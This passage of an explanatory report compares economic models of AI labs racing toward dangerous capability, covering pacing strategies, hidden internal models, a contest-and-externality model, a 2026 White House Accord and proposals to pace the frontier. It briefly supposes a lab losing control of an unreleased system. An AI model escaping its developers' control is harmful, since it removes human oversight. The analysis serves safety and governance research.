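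Faster news about a rival can even prevent firms from stopping. Suppose the chance that a rival is rational is 8.3 percent. If news takes more than 2.3 years to arrive on average, two rational firms can stop together on an agreed date. With a shorter delay, each is tempted to race a little longer to check that the other has really stopped, so there is no equilibrium in which they stop. Stopping becomes possible again only when the delay falls below about seven months, because a firm that stops first can then expect a quick response. This intermediate range of delays that rule out stopping disappears if the chance that the rival is rational is above about 12 percent.

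### Waiting for safety to catch up

AI labs usually discuss temporary pauses, which the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* allows. Its safety threshold rises at a fixed speed *g*, expressed as a fraction of a firm's maximum development speed. In the running example, *g* would be about one half if both dates were certain, because alignment research takes six years to reach the level that capability reaches in three. A firm that has raced ahead must therefore slow down for safety to catch up.

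Above the threshold, the hazard rate stays constant or rises with the distance. Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. Under *racing*, a firm always develops at full speed. Under *pacing*, its speed depends on where it stands:

- Tied firms race up to the threshold and then advance with it at speed *g*. If they are already slightly above it they pause, and if they are far above it they race.
- A firm that is behind races to catch up.
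- A firm that is ahead does whatever pays best against a racing follower. It may slow down at once, or race a little further and then wait for its rival or for safety.

The strategy that can last depends on the *effective hazard*, the constant hazard rate that would make a race starting from the threshold equally valuable to the firms. With *α* and *β* defined as before, there are three regions.

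1. Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is an equilibrium and the firms cannot keep pacing from the threshold. The extra profit from racing together outweighs the danger.
2. From there up to (1 − *g*)*α*, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Both firms would prefer pacing, but one that slows down alone against a rival that always races only loses ground.
3. Above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. The danger is so great that a firm gains by slowing down briefly even if its rival never does.

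In a hypothetical case with a constant hazard above the threshold, *α* is 0.5, *β* is 0.45 and the interest rate is 10 percent.

| Speed of safety progress, as a share of top development speed | Pacing can last from a yearly hazard rate of | Racing is no longer an equilibrium above |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0375 | 0.375 |
| 50% | 0.025 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.005 | 0.05 |

Both outcomes are possible across a wide range of danger levels here because profits depend mostly on being ahead. In much of this range, the labs' expectations of one another matter more than the exact level of danger.

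Whether firms pause also depends on how far behind safety is at the start. With *g* at one half and a hazard rate of 0.1 a year, tied firms above the threshold would pause for up to eight years while safety caught up. At 0.03 a year, they would wait at most about 15 months. If safety needs longer than the maximum wait to catch up, they race even under the pacing strategy.

Faster safety progress favours pacing because a firm that races gains less ground on a fast-moving threshold. But it may not end the race, because if danger rises gradually from zero above the threshold, a racing firm also stays closer to safety, and the danger from racing shrinks along with the gain. In the hypothetical case, racing remains an equilibrium however close *g* comes to full speed if each year's worth of development above the threshold adds less than 0.025 to the yearly hazard rate.

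Cooperation does not always mean staying safe, either. Fudenberg and Koh show that both firms can do better than pacing in some cases by taking turns to develop above the threshold, including in this case at a hazard rate of 0.1.

The fixed *g* is a serious limit here. One of the main reasons for a real lab to pause is to move its capability researchers to safety work and make the threshold rise faster, but a firm in the model cannot do this. Safety research also helps rivals, so labs might leave too much of it to one another. A model in which firms choose only how fast to develop cannot show how serious that problem is.

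### Hidden internal models

Labs often use a model internally before releasing it. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it. Until the lab deploys the model, rivals don't see it and it brings neither profit nor danger.

The lag lets a firm race in secret and gain a lead before its rival finds out and can race in response. Pacing cannot last if the effective hazard is in the lowest region, however short the lag, while in the highest region it can last with any lag. In between, provided the hazard never rises too high, there is a maximum lag at which pacing can last. With *g* at one half in the hypothetical case, this maximum is 3.8 years at a hazard rate of 0.1, but only three and a half months at 0.03. A delay of a few months before release could therefore undermine restraint when the danger is moderate.

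The assumption that hidden models are harmless is doubtful, because a lab could lose control of a system it has never released. If so, cheating would become dangerous before it became profitable, which should make it less tempting. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working in the labs could shorten the lag by reporting on unreleased models.

### Separating the prize from the shared danger

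The labs in Gan's model follow the takeoff equations given earlier and devote a fixed 5 percent of their computing power to safety research. If they avoid a shared catastrophe, they compete for a commercial prize, which a lab is more likely to win if it arrives earlier. A lab that arrives a year before two rivals who are tied with each other wins 55 percent of the time.

Two forces make the labs go faster than they would choose to go together. One is this contest. The other is the *hazard externality*, the tendency of each lab to count only its own share of the danger its speed adds. Under a common rule, the labs would accept another month of delay if it lowered the cumulative hazard by more than the monthly interest rate *r*. For *N* racing labs, the reduction must exceed

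*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

*κ* is the strength of the contest, and *π* is the prize's share of what the labs stand to gain. With three labs, the contest accounts for 0.075 of the 0.083 total.

The table shows what happens when either force is removed.

| Forces at work | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and externality | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
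| Externality only | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest first lowers the risk by 63 points, or 91 percent of the gap between racing and a common rule. Removing it after the externality closes only 39 percent of that gap. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts a third of the danger acts as if every benefit of speed, including a better chance at the prize, were three times as large. The contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap when averaged over both orders. That share drops to 44 percent if the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75.

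These shares also depend on Gan's assumption that racing labs devote half their computing power to capability research. In some cases, labs would not choose half however strong the contest between them. When the takeoff takes less than about 13 months at full speed, the same danger is concentrated in fewer months, and a lab can reduce its exposure by getting through them faster. In a nine-month takeoff, a lab whose rivals use 50 percent would rather slow almost to a halt or go to the 95 percent maximum. Labs also would not choose 50 percent if the risk at full speed is below about 12 percent, because the danger is then so small that interest and the externality alone would push them higher.

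Open publication would remove both forces if every lab shared its capability findings immediately. No lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would advance all the others, so each lab would take into account all the danger its research added. The labs would slow to the pace of the common rule. But a lab that kept one finding to itself would gain a lead, and late publication would restore part of the contest. Foreign rivals could also use the published findings.

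One lab slowing down alone achieves much less than a common rule. If one of the three cuts its research share to 0.06 percent, the others slow only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, and that drop is about a quarter of the one a common rule would bring.

### Why the models disagree

In Gan's model, a voluntary pledge to go slowly would collapse, because each lab could speed up without its rivals responding. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the same pledge can last if breaking it starts a race. The results differ because Gan assumes that each lab chooses a constant pace. That assumption fits a lab that has committed to a building programme years ahead, but not one that can change its research plans within weeks.

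The models also differ on whether greater danger makes labs more careful. It does in *Racing to Ruin*, because stopping ends the danger. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a version in which the danger from the technology already built continues after everyone stops. The firms then stop only when

*m*(*t*, *t*) ≤ *λ*′(*t*)/(*r* + *λ*(*t*)),

where *λ*′(*t*) is the rate at which the hazard increases as technology advances. Raising the hazard by the same amount at every level makes the right side smaller and so prolongs the race, because the firms have less of a future to protect. In the market-share example, the ceiling would disappear altogether.

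In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, danger also continues during a pause, but the firms can expect safety to catch up. For labs that already have a dangerous system, the case for stopping may therefore depend on whether alignment research is progressing.

More transparency helps cooperation in the model with hidden models but can hurt it in *Racing to Ruin*. It can hurt only if there is a real chance that the rival will never stop, which the other model rules out. The effect also depends on what the labs reveal. Rivals need to know how capable a lab's systems are to enforce a pause, whereas under Gan's open publication they learn how to build the systems.

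### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six AI and chip companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company promises internal controls on its models, an internal team to make sure those controls work, an outside auditor and oversight by a committee of its board. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord sets no penalties and no limit on the speed of AI development.

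Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, since each lab gains as much from speed as before. Audits might still lead labs to do more safety research, but the labs would also race faster, which would cancel part of the benefit. In Gan's model, with 25 percent of computing power reserved for safety, racing labs put all the rest into capability research and leave none for customers. If audits instead made safety research more productive, faster racing would cancel between a quarter and a third of the reduction in risk.

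In Fudenberg and Koh's model, an auditor could also shorten the lag by telling rivals about unreleased AI models, which might make pacing possible. But the accord does not require companies to publish audit results. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. These meetings could help them learn what to expect of one another, but may raise antitrust concerns.

### Proposals to pace the frontier

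In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed a slowdown close to what the pacing strategy prescribes at the safety threshold. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably. If the danger is in the middle region, such statements might help move the labs from racing to pacing. But they are weak evidence of what a lab will do, because even a lab that intends to race would like its rivals to slow down.

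The November sequel goes further. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the sequel's five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators with the same access as employees, a speed limit to prevent fully automated self-improvement, and pacing itself. The evaluators would address the problem of hidden models. The speed limit is closer to Gan's common rule, if it binds every lab.

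Anthropic's delay in training its next model can look futile or sensible, depending on which race model one uses. In Gan's model, one lab's restraint achieves little unless a rule binds the others too. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a leader that waits while its followers race is following the pacing strategy. Rivals would keep working during the delay whether or not they were following that strategy, so a better test is whether they slow down after drawing level. They could draw level soon, given how close the leading labs are.

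Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race. In Gan's model, labs that acted only in their joint interest would slow down dramatically, so self-regulation could work if it bound every lab. But the labs would still ignore what customers lose by waiting and what everyone else loses in a catastrophe. A government would have to weigh both.

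A rule that covered only American labs would also have to account for China. If Gan's common rule is allowed to delay the end of the takeoff by at most 12 months, it lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75 percent to 47 percent. The learn-then-replay policy lowers it much further with the same 12 months, because it puts safety research first.
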